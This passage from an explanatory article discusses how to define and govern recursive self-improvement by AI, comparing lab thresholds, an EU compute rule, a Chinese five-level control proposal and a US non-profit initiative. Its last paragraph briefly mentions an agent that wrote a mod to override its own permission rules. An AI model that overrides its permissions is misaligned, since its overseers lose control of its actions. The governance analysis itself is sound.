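Many proposals are about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which builds a still better one. Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that researchers lack clear frameworks even for thinking about its likely outcomes. Definitions also differ. Scribner describes it in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. In *How to govern self-improving AI* (2026), Ginns, Preston and Murray include any system that proposes, makes, evaluates and integrates changes to "itself or its successor" without human involvement.

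The second definition could cover an agent whose weights never change. CoEvoSkills, which writes, tests and revises its own skills, would arguably meet it, and so would the Darwin Gödel Machine. But it would be excessive to treat the fix for the swapped columns like the automated development of a new frontier model.

The limits already in use mostly concern models and research. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework based its critical threshold for self-improvement on how far AI had automated or accelerated research. One sign of reaching the threshold was a generational model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. According to a system card quoted by Willison, Anthropic limits Claude's help with frontier model development, such as designing training systems. Neither measure would restrict an ordinary agent that edits its own instruction file.

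As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A configuration change involves no training, so it cannot reach this threshold, whatever new powers it gives the agent.

A commentary in China, Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"), criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for starting from a model's capability and catastrophic risk. It proposes controls that depend on how much of the improvement loop the AI carries out:

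| Level | What the AI does | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes structures | Limits on resources and permissions, and outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the development process | A special licence and continuous audit |
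| 5 | Completes the whole loop | No unsupervised development |

Huxiu would also prevent any single system from controlling every stage and require human approval for all major changes. These levels fit configuration changes better than a threshold based on training, because an agent could reach level 2 or 3 by rewriting its harness. The approval requirement would still need a definition of "major", and the levels depend more on how independently the AI works than on what a change allows it to do.

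The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, is working on thresholds with the Future of Life Institute. Its launch notice, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), announced an $875,000 grant and included "self-modifying AI systems" in the scope, a phrase broad enough to cover an agent that rewrites its own instructions. IST acknowledges on the project's page, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, that there is no consensus on what oversight should look like.

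For the same project, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The article is the first in a series and isn't binding. The distinction will matter for ordinary products too. A low enough threshold for training would cover Irregular's agent, which fine-tuned its own model, but not an agent that wrote a mod to override its permission rules.
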